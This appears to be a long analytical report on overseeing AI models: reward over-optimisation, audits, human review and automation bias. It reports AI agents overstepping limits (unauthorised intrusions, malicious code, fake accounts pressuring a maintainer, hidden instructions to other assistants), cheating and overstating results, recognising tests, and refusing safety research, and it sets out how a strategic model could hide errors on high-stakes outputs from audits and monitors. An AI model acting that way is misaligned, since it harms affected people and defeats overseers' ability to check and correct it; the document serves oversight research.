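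A small systematic bias can have a larger effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a case in which raters' condition when rating changes how often they prefer one kind of reply from 50% to 53%. A standard reward model would turn this into a score difference of about 0.12. By the formula for regularised training, with λ at 0.05, a model that originally gave both kinds equally often would then give the favoured kind 92% of the time.

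### Measuring over-optimisation

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect. They optimised a model's outputs against one judge and scored the outputs with a better one. Optimising too far against the weaker judge lowered the better judge's score, with both best-of-n selection and training. For best-of-n, the better judge's score followed a curve of the form d(α − βd), where d measures the distance from the original model and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve rises until d reaches α/(2β), then falls.

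*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows the same pattern in an exact calculation with only five possible outputs. As optimisation against a faulty score gets stronger, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.40. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows the pattern when a judge marks medical answers against a rubric, a list of criteria. A trusted score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training and had declined by step 600, while the score used in training climbed to 72%.

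Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found a milder outcome. They trained small models against small reward models and used two larger reward models as the trusted judge. The trusted score stopped rising but did not collapse, probably because of regularisation. By the end of training, 41–66% of the gain in the training score did not appear in the trusted score.

Two of Wang and colleagues' reward models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, each ranked 79.8% of test pairs correctly, but the models trained with them developed opposite faults. Wang and colleagues asked the trained models ordinary factual questions and questions about things that don't exist, such as invented laws and novels.

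| Model | Made up details about things that don't exist | Gave no answer to factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 83–95% | 10–21% |
| Trained with the Qwen reward model | 97–100% | 10% |
| Trained with the Llama reward model | 17–30% | 67–98% |

The Qwen reward model gave high scores for confident details, and the Llama one for explaining how to look something up. Neither could check facts. The models being trained tended to agree with wrong answers that a user suggested, but this barely changed in training. The reward models neither penalised nor rewarded it.

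More accurate judges reduced the problem. Wang and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of 64 replies. With models trained on 5,000 comparisons, 42% of the gain in score was not a real improvement, compared with 17% for models trained on 80,000.

### Research that people optimise for approval

Human reviewers are judges too, and training on their approval can have the same effect. Companies hope to have AI agents do more alignment research, including assessing whether the next model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents trained on human approval could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment, even if none of them is covertly pursuing a hidden goal.

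The argument concerns tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An example is deciding what an honesty test on today's models implies about a much more capable model. If training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of, it removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

Suppose agents write 1,000 papers, of which 100 have an obvious error and another 100 have a subtle one. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they reject 100 papers, and 11% of those they accept are wrong. Training then cuts the obvious errors to 10 but doesn't reduce the subtle ones. Reviewers now reject only 19 papers, so the agents appear to have improved fivefold, but 9% of the accepted papers are still wrong. If training also rewards exaggeration and the number of subtle errors rises to 150, reviewers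 reject only 24 papers, but 14% of the accepted ones are wrong.

There is some evidence that approval and quality are already diverging. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that AI reviewers' ratings of an agent's work can be poorly correlated with its real progress, partly because runs that cheat and overstate their results look better. Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating when not told to look for it. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from April 2026, tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. People can catch many such failures today, but they would find this more difficult in harder research.

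AI agents may also make mistakes that no human would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. They could produce papers faster than people can review them carefully, or rely on arguments that no human can follow.

Combining the papers is harder if they share assumptions, and papers by agents with the same training are likely to. Reviewers also share biases, and whole fields share methods. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of results can depend on each other even if no two are correlated, so checking pairs isn't enough. The dependence can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't will fail at once. Asking an agent to pick the few most important papers would simplify the calculation, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice.

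Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), because much of alignment research is experimental work that resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. But that record depends on repeated testing, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that there may be no second try after a mistaken safety assessment.

In the online discussion of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, one reader argues that people will know AI research is unreliable and give it less weight. The main harm would then be lost productivity, with millions of AI papers worth only as much as thousands of human ones. This is a good reason to doubt that people would believe everything the agents produced, but discounting each paper separately doesn't solve the problem of shared assumptions. For example, the ten papers each seem to double the odds that a model is safe, but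 together they justify only one doubling. A cautious reader who counts each paper as raising the odds by only 50% would still multiply the odds by about 58.

Another reader, who works on testing robots and vehicles, thinks part of the task is easier than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Testers can list the situations that matter and measure how many they have covered, instead of making one overall judgement. This would help find ordinary failures, though the reader accepts that it wouldn't solve the problem of correlated evidence or show whether a test is relevant to alignment.

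Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for this work. Developers could train them on similar tasks that people can judge well and hope that the skill carries over, but they would have to judge the hard tasks to confirm that it had. Or they could break hard tasks into easier ones, for example through debate, but some of the smaller tasks would still need difficult judgements.

### When an average score is enough to train on

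With best-of-n selection, a developer can limit the damage from rare errors by keeping n small. If a judge badly overrates one reply in 10,000, a batch of 10 includes such a reply about 0.1% of the time, and a batch of 1,000 does about 9.5% of the time. If a product shows the best of a few replies and no single bad reply does much harm, the developer can reasonably decide whether to use the judge based on its average accuracy on typical outputs.

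Using a judge for training requires more evidence because training changes which outputs are typical. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse than before training, while judges at 92% or more improved it. That gives developers a rough minimum, but higher accuracy may add little. In another study, a far more accurate checker improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. A judge's accuracy can also fall as the model it marks gets better. The share of wrong answers that one checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger.

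Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a judge's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted judge's score alongside the training score. A developer can then stop training when the trusted score stops rising. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a stopping rule of this kind, with a bound on the regret. If the trusted judge is reliable and marks a random sample of the final model's outputs, the average score is enough to decide whether to keep the model for low-stakes work. That average can't rule out rare failures, and it's of little use for safety research if the trusted judge has the same blind spots as the training judge.

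A developer can also use some of the trusted marks during training. Wang and colleagues replaced the reward model's score with the trusted one on a random share of outputs and applied a penalty when the reward model's score was much too high. A separate judge then compared the final models' replies with those from before training. It preferred the new replies 66.6% of the time with no checks, only 67.2% with checks on 2% of outputs and a large penalty, and 71.4% with checks on 20% of outputs and a penalty a tenth as large.

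## How a strategic model could place its errors where they cost most

Selection and training can concentrate a model's errors where its judge can't detect them, even if the model has no goal of its own. A strategic model chooses where to err in pursuit of a goal its overseers don't share. It could do far more damage with the same number of errors by making them in the outputs that matter most.

### What the same error rate can cost

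Suppose a company's model produces 10,000 outputs with 99% accuracy, so 100 of them are wrong. A mistake would cost $1,000 on any of 100 high-stakes outputs and $1 on any of the other 9,900. If every output were wrong, the mistakes would cost $109,900 in total, or $10.99 per output on average.

If the errors fall at random, the expected loss is 100 × $10.99 = $1,099. If they all fall on the costly outputs, the loss is $100,000, about 91 times as much.

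| Errors on costly outputs | Errors on cheap outputs | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $100 |
| 1 | 99 | $1,099 |
| 10 | 90 | $10,090 |
| 100 | 0 | $100,000 |

The model is 99% accurate in every row. The top row might describe a model that works more carefully when more is at stake, so an uneven spread of errors can also help the company. In the third row, nine-tenths of the errors do little damage, but the total loss is still nine times what random errors would cause.

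To generalise, let S be the stake of a randomly chosen output, and let W be 1 if that output is wrong and 0 if it is right. The expected loss per output is the average of S × W, which equals

ε × (mean of S) + Cov(S, W).

The covariance, Cov(S, W), is positive when errors tend to fall on high-stakes outputs. If errors are independent of the stakes, it is zero, and the expected loss is ε times the mean stake. The company can calculate ε from an accuracy figure, but not the covariance. The covariance can be positive even if the model has no strategy, for example because high-stakes cases are often unusual and models tend to do worse on unusual cases.

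To find the worst case, imagine that the model is wrong on a $1 output and right on a $1,000 output. Swapping the two results leaves the error rate unchanged and adds $999 to the loss. Once no swap can increase the loss, the errors fill the costliest ε share of the outputs, so

worst-case loss per output = ε × (mean stake of the costliest ε share).

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst share of a distribution. Banks use it to describe their average loss on, for example, the worst 1% of days. If the error rate is ε, the highest-stakes ε share of outputs can't account for more than the total stakes, so concentrated errors can cause at most 1/ε times the loss of independent ones. At an error rate of 1%, the limit is 100 times. The example comes close to this limit because its high-stakes outputs account for 91% of the total stakes.

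Improving the model's accuracy may do little to reduce the worst-case loss, which occurs when all the errors fall on the highest-stakes outputs. Suppose a fifth of the outputs account for four-fifths of the stakes, and the same pattern repeats within that fifth, as in a Pareto distribution. The highest-stakes 1% of outputs then account for about 53% of the stakes, and the highest-stakes 0.1% for about 38%. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the loss from random errors by 90% but the worst-case loss by only 27%.

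Ordinary training doesn't necessarily steer errors away from the outputs where they would do the most harm. Developers typically train for average performance, and the Alignment Research Center points out that this can fail to control rare events that cause significant harm. If training penalises every error equally, a model gets the same reward whether it is wrong about something trivial or something vital.

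### Why calibration doesn't reveal the difference

Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated in both the random and the worst case. Suppose the model gives 95% confidence to 2,000 outputs, including all the costly ones, and 100% to the other 8,000. All 100 errors are in the 95% group, so each score matches its group's accuracy.

If the errors fall at random within the 95% group, about five of them will be on costly outputs, and the loss will be around $5,095. If they fall on exactly the 100 costly outputs, the loss will be $100,000. The expected calibration error is zero in both cases, and the Brier score and AUROC are also unchanged, because all three depend only on how many outputs are right at each confidence level.

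The company could avoid these errors by accepting only outputs with 100% confidence. But if the model gave every output 99% confidence, no threshold would separate these errors from the other outputs.

The company could detect the problem by checking calibration separately on the outputs where errors do the most harm, since the model gets none of them right. But it would first have to know which outputs those were.

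### Counting errors and weighing them

An auditor who checks 300 of the 10,000 outputs at random should find about three errors, whether or not the errors are concentrated. An auditor who only counts errors can't tell any of the rows in the table apart.

Recording what each error would have cost makes it much easier to detect a model that concentrates its errors on costly outputs. If errors fell at random, the chance that three of them would all be on costly outputs is about one in a million. But a random sample of 300 outputs contains only about three costly ones, and one such sample in 20 contains none. A sample of this size could easily miss a milder concentration. If the model is wrong on 10% of the costly outputs, as in the third row, checking three of them will find no errors 73% of the time.

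The auditor can do better by choosing outputs with a probability proportional to their stakes. Financial auditors call this monetary unit sampling, and it makes a $10,000 invoice 100 times as likely to be picked as a $100 one. The share of wrong outputs in such a sample estimates

(total stakes of the wrong outputs) / (total stakes of all outputs).

In the example, this share is 1% when the errors are random and 91% when they are all on costly outputs. Ten checks would usually find no errors in the first case and about nine in the second. In the third row, the share is 9.2%, and 30 checks would find at least one error 94% of the time, compared with 26% if the errors were random.

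A clean audit also puts a tighter limit on the possible loss when the auditor samples outputs in proportion to their stakes. By the rule of three, after 300 such checks without an error, the auditor can have 95% confidence that the model has lost no more than 1% of the total stakes, or $1,099. After 300 clean checks of a uniform sample, the error rate could still be 1%, and the loss could be $100,000. With only 100 costly outputs, the auditor could check them all, but weighted sampling also works when there are far too many to check.

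Anthropic used a similar idea to search for serious incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. After finding the fourth, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that were flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A random sample of a million transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four. However, the reviewer was also a Claude model and might share some blind spots with the models it was checking.

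### When the model judges stakes better than the auditor

A weighted audit can fail if the auditor misjudges the stakes. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which the company believed Claude could have had internet access. It missed another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, including the one that contained the fourth incident. This was an ordinary oversight, but a strategic model that knew what its overseers had missed could exploit it.

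Suppose the auditor recognises 90 of the 100 costly outputs and values the other 10 at $1 each. A strategic model makes errors on those 10 and on 90 cheap outputs. The true loss is $10,090, but the auditor counts 100 errors at $1 each and estimates a loss of $100. If the errors had been random, the estimate would have been about $999. The strategic model therefore appears to cause about a tenth of the loss of a model with random errors, when it actually causes about nine times as much.

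If the true stakes are never more than r times the auditor's estimates, the true loss is at most r times the calculated loss. The auditor's largest underestimate therefore matters much more than the typical one. An auditor who underestimates some stakes by half, and none by more, can double the calculated loss to get an upper bound. Here r is 1,000, so the bound is $100,000, which is almost useless to the auditor.

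Overseers could give every output a minimum stake, so that the audit also covers outputs that seem unimportant. This requires more checks, and it helps only if the auditor who sees an error recognises how harmful it was. Overseers could also make the stakes harder for the model to judge, for instance by hiding the question they care about among others.

Some harmful outputs might not count as errors. Buhl and colleagues consider an AI research agent that sabotages a project over a long period with misleading but technically true statements. An auditor who checked only whether each statement was correct would find no errors, even with perfect knowledge of the stakes.

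### Looking for the worst subpopulation

An auditor who can't estimate stakes can still look for places where errors gather. In 2021, Mike Li, Hongseok Namkoong and Shangzhou Xia proposed a way to measure a model's performance on the worst subpopulation of a given size. The auditor chooses some attributes of the inputs, such as topic and length, and a minimum share of the inputs, α. Let h(Z) be the chance that the model is wrong on an input with attributes Z. The worst-case error rate is then

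the average of h(Z) over the α share of inputs where h(Z) is highest.

This is CVaR again, applied to error rates instead of stakes. The auditor doesn't have to list the groups in advance, because the calculation covers every group that the chosen attributes can define, including combinations such as long questions about tax.

Suppose the 10,000 outputs cover 200 topics, with 50 outputs on each, and the outputs where errors would do the most harm are all those on two of the topics. If all the errors are on those two topics, the worst 1% of inputs have an error rate of 100%, and the worst 5% have a rate of 20%. If the errors are independent of topic, every topic has an underlying error rate of 1%. The auditor can therefore detect the concentration without knowing how much harm a mistake on any topic would do.

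Some topics will have more errors than others just by chance. Li, Namkoong and Xia therefore use one set of data to predict where the model does worst and another to measure how badly it does there.

The result depends on which attributes the auditor chooses. If the costly outputs are spread evenly across all 200 topics, every topic has an error rate of about 1%, and the auditor finds nothing wrong. If the attributes instead describe each input completely, and the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the worst 1% is just the 1% of inputs it gets wrong. Its error rate there is 100% wherever the errors fall. The attributes need to be detailed enough to capture what makes an output costly but broad enough to group similar inputs.

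### What the strategy would require

A model would need several things to concentrate its errors deliberately:

1. a goal that the errors would serve
2. the ability to recognise which outputs are costly
3. some way to predict which outputs its overseers will check
4. enough control to be right on most outputs and wrong on chosen ones
5. consistency between the many copies of the model that a company runs.

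Some of the best recent evidence comes from a July 2026 incident during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and it also had internet access. It submitted malicious code to an unrelated, real software project, created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the 43 test runs. The testers had disabled the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its general release models.

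### Evidence about goals

Mythos 5 was probably trying to complete its task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines how the model justified the attack. The model often claimed that the maintainer was a simulated character in the test, but its reasons didn't support this. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project had a file of instructions for Claude, though human programmers who use Claude have such files too.

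Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification and looked for them in several models' answers. All those they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is unlikely to be the cause. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They think the model was probably motivated by finishing the task, but their evidence is indirect because they knew little about how Anthropic trained it.

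Anthropic found a similar pattern in the four earlier incidents. Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and it would do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. In all these cases, the models made mistakes where doing so helped them carry on, not at random. But that differs from planning to be wrong wherever it would hurt the overseers most. A model whose only goal is to finish its task has no reason to add a harmful error when it can complete the task honestly.

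In a more direct test, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) used four frontier models as coding assistants inside an AI lab to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in the research, but refusals are easy to notice and would be a poor way to hide an error. These models are also much older than Mythos 5.

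Researchers disagree about how to interpret evidence of this kind. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of human-like misalignment need stronger evidence before critical safety decisions depend on them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people will conclude too readily that models are safe, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. Both points seem right. The published evidence doesn't establish that any current model has a hidden goal of this kind, and the tests are too weak to rule one out.

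### Evidence that models recognise what is at stake

Models can often tell that an action would be harmful, at least when someone asks. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer.

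With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the test. But even with 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Of the seven models tested this way, all except Claude Opus 5.5 frequently attacked even though they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the question, and it was clear in only three models when the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real.

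This is a problem for any audit that relies on asking a model questions. Mythos 5 could have scored well on a test of recognising harmful actions, and the auditor would still have learned little about what it does during a difficult task.

A strategic model would also have to use its knowledge of the stakes while it worked. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the attacks included any explicit reasoning about harm. Judging which outputs matter most in a large research project may be even harder. When METR (2026), an independent evaluator, gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

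### Evidence that models recognise tests and audits

To find out how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of its attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The rate was 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among newer Claude models, it was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

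The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its attempts, but it identified the purpose of the test 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the apparent rapid progress comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

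Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its attempts that its tool results were fabricated, yet it had the second-highest rate of attacks. It might have behaved differently if it had thought real people could be hurt, but the attacks were outside its instructions either way.

Recognising a test is also different from predicting an audit. A test is artificial and may look it. An auditor can instead choose from real outputs after the model has produced them, so the inputs contain no clue about which ones will be checked. A model might still guess that auditors are more likely to check outputs where an error would do more harm, but that would give it a reason to be careful with them.

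Even so, a few serious errors could get through. If the auditor checks a tenth of the high-stakes outputs and always recognises an error, the chance of catching at least one error is 65% if there are ten, but only 10% if there is one. The audit may also come too late, after the output has taken effect. Overseers would have to check every output that could cause a catastrophe before using it.

### Control over errors and consistency between copies

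A strategic model wouldn't need to control all its errors. Suppose 90 of the 100 errors in the original example are accidental and fall at random, and the model deliberately places the other 10 on outputs where an error costs $1,000. The accidental errors cost about $900 and the deliberate ones $10,000. The total is about eleven times the loss from 100 random errors, and the model's accuracy is still 99%.

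But the deliberate errors would have to look like honest ones, and there is less evidence that current models can manage this. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act harmfully without getting caught. It acknowledges, though, that these capabilities could be stronger than it thinks and might change suddenly as models get larger. METR thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but its test tasks weren't hard enough to put an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

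The simulated challenges also suggest that a lack of ability keeps some models from attacking. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, their written reasoning mostly described practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. The other five models' reasoning was mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task's scope. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that models in the first group might attack more often where attacking is easier.

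In the AISI incident, investigators could read the model's reasoning, which made its behaviour much easier to understand. Access to a model's reasoning won't always be enough to catch a harmful action in time. Anthropic's monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's false justifications made its actions seem acceptable.

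A company may run thousands of copies of a model on different tasks. If the damage requires many errors, the copies would all have to follow the same strategy, perhaps without communicating. Being the same model might help, but Mythos 5 behaved differently from run to run, even on similar challenges. If each copy revealed the strategy on one task in 1,000, the chance of completing 10,000 tasks without revealing it would be about 1 in 22,000. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers could also try to prevent suspicious correlations between outputs over long periods.

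If a single error could do enough harm, the copy making it would not need to coordinate with other copies. The others would only have to avoid revealing the plan, which would be easy if most of them never encountered a situation where it applied. Looking for patterns across many outputs would then do little to help detect the plan.

### METR's assessment of the overall risk

Anthropic concluded in its *Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's best guess was that this conclusion was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR thought the report fell far short of what it would take to confidently rule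 out misalignment.

This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions, and METR's conclusions didn't change during the company's review.

If limited capabilities are the main reason to think the risk is low, that reason will weaken as models improve. A more capable model could judge stakes more accurately and make its deliberate errors harder to tell from honest ones. This may happen soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public information and examined the risks from models that automate AI research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

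## Human review of single outputs from a mostly accurate model

If a model might hide harmful errors among honest mistakes, a person could check each important output before anyone acts on it. Bob could also check his algebra answer. But reviewers sometimes reject correct answers, and when most of a model's answers are correct, reviewers have far more chances to introduce an error than to fix one.

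### When a check beats accepting everything

Take a yes-or-no question, and let a be the probability that the model is right. A reviewer overturns wrong answers at rate h and right ones at rate f. With only two options, overturning a wrong answer always makes it right, so

final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h.

Accepting everything the model says, which is called deference, gives an accuracy of a. The review changes that by (1 − a)h − af, so it improves accuracy only when

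h/f > a/(1 − a).

To overturn more wrong answers than right ones, a reviewer must overturn wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate of right ones if the model is 95% accurate, and more than 99 times if it is 99% accurate. The table shows the results for a reviewer who overturns 60% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, a ratio of 30.

| Model's accuracy | Ratio needed | Accuracy after review |
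|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 88.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 94.2% |
| 95% | 19 | 96.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 97.6% |

In 1,000 answers from the 99% accurate model, this reviewer fixes 6 of the 10 errors and adds about 20 new ones.

Some reviewers work out every answer themselves and always use their own result. If they are equally accurate whether the model is right or wrong, they do better than accepting every output only if they are more accurate than the model. But a reviewer who overturns answers only on strong evidence can help while knowing much less than the model. For example, a pharmacist who looks up doses in a reference book might catch half of the wrong doses and mistakenly reject one in 1,000 of the correct ones. The pharmacist is then 500 times as likely to reject a wrong dose as a correct one, which is enough to help even when the model is 99% accurate.

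A review that fails the condition can still be useful. In the last row of the table, 23% of the answers that the reviewer wants to overturn are wrong, compared with 1% of all answers. Reversing them all would do harm, but sending them to a second, more careful reviewer would make sense, and someone who simply deferred to the model would not know which answers to send.

On questions with more than two possible answers, a reviewer may replace one wrong answer with another, so h should count only the errors that the reviewer corrects.

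### Weighing the two mistakes by cost

Deference can give the highest average accuracy and still be the wrong policy. Let L be the loss when a wrong answer stands and K the cost of overturning a right one. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, a review reduces the expected loss when

h/f > a/(1 − a) × K/L.

Suppose an AI agent proposes 1,000 commands, 10 of which would each do $10,000 of damage. Blocking a good command costs $50 in delay. A reviewer who blocks half of the harmful commands and 10% of the good ones lowers the share of correct decisions from 99% to 89.6%, but also cuts the loss from $100,000 to about $55,000. If each check costs $20 of the reviewer's time, the total is about $75,000, still less than the loss without review. The reviewer is 5 times as likely to block a harmful command as a good one. Before counting the reviewer's time, that ratio has to exceed only about 0.5 to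 reduce the loss, though it would have to exceed 99 to improve accuracy.

This version treats all errors as equally costly and equally easy to catch. If a reviewer catches 90 errors that cost $1 each and misses 10 that cost $1,000 each, h is 90%, but the review prevents less than 1% of the loss. Selection and training can also favour errors that pass review, so a value of h measured on older outputs may be too high.

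### Reviewers who know the model is usually right

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments comparing people's judgements with always accepting an AI model's answers. Participants answered two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was right 75% of the time, so to do better than always accepting its answers, they had to overturn its wrong answers at more than three times the rate of its right ones.

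In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot. Those who only chatted with it got 69% right, significantly below the model's 75%. Others first read the model's arguments for both possible answers and got 73% right, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

An extended version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), gives enough detail to estimate h and f. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, so h was 37.5%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that f was about 18%. The ratio of h to f is about 2.1, below the 3 they needed. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the participant only had to agree with it.

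In 40 of the other cases, participants got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. This would be harder with a model whose wrong answers were consistent. Questioning a model can also backfire. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged a model's mistakes and it responded with flattery and other persuasion techniques.

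The second experiment gave reviewers much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, then researched online for about 20 minutes without other AI tools. Half of them also got a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. The freelancers with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, so neither group beat the 75% they would have got by accepting every answer.

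The freelancers became more confident in the model's answer after they did their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many who found no evidence against the answer treated that as confirmation. One freelancer who had become more confident in a wrong answer reported seeing "no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer".

Finding no problem with an answer is weak evidence that it is right if the search would probably have missed one. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and never for right ones. If it finds nothing, confidence in a 75% accurate model's answer should rise only to about 79%. The suggested research questions often didn't help either. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

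A separate group of ten people who used web search without seeing the model's answers scored 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 freelancers in the main experiment, while two others scored below 60%. The group is too small to show that people do better without AI, but its results suggest that choosing good reviewers could matter a lot.

These results come from old models, non-experts and simple forms of help. Recchia and colleagues say they reveal little about the prospects for better methods of oversight. But the results do cast doubt on an encouraging finding from 2022, when Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people using a chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, longer conversations were less likely to end in a right answer. People may have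 done well by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest. That strategy keeps f low, but as models learn more, they will make fewer errors that an ordinary person knows enough to correct.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied it in three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Hidden instructions determined whether an AI assistant answered correctly. In the first experiment, compared with having no assistant, access to one raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Rewards for right answers and feedback on mistakes did not eliminate this pattern. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), using the assistant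 also made people more confident, even though it was wrong about half the time.

If those effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, access to the assistant would raise people's average accuracy whenever it was right more than 37.5% of the time. With a 95% accurate assistant, the gain would be 23 points. People would still do worse than on their own in the 5% of cases where the assistant was wrong, which are the cases where a reviewer is supposed to help.

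Doctors trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course that included such training. They diagnosed six fictional cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. They scored 84.9% on average with unaltered advice and 73.3% when researchers put errors into the advice for three of the cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the bad advice affected only those three cases, it lowered scores on them by about 28 points. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether partly wrong advice was worse than none.

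A run of correct answers from a model may make reviewers less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

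*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to try hard. The doctors and radiologists were also experts judging cases in their own fields, so expertise doesn't always prevent automation bias. But the studies of doctors and radiologists used staged advice that was wrong much more often than a 95% accurate model would be.

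In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Making corrections easier could therefore raise h, though it might also raise f.

### Aids that help people find errors

Some forms of help make people better at spotting wrong answers. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, participants who read arguments for both sides were more accurate when the model was wrong, although this analysis was exploratory. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which links to sources and visible inconsistencies in the model's explanations each reduced reliance on wrong answers. But explanations in general made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

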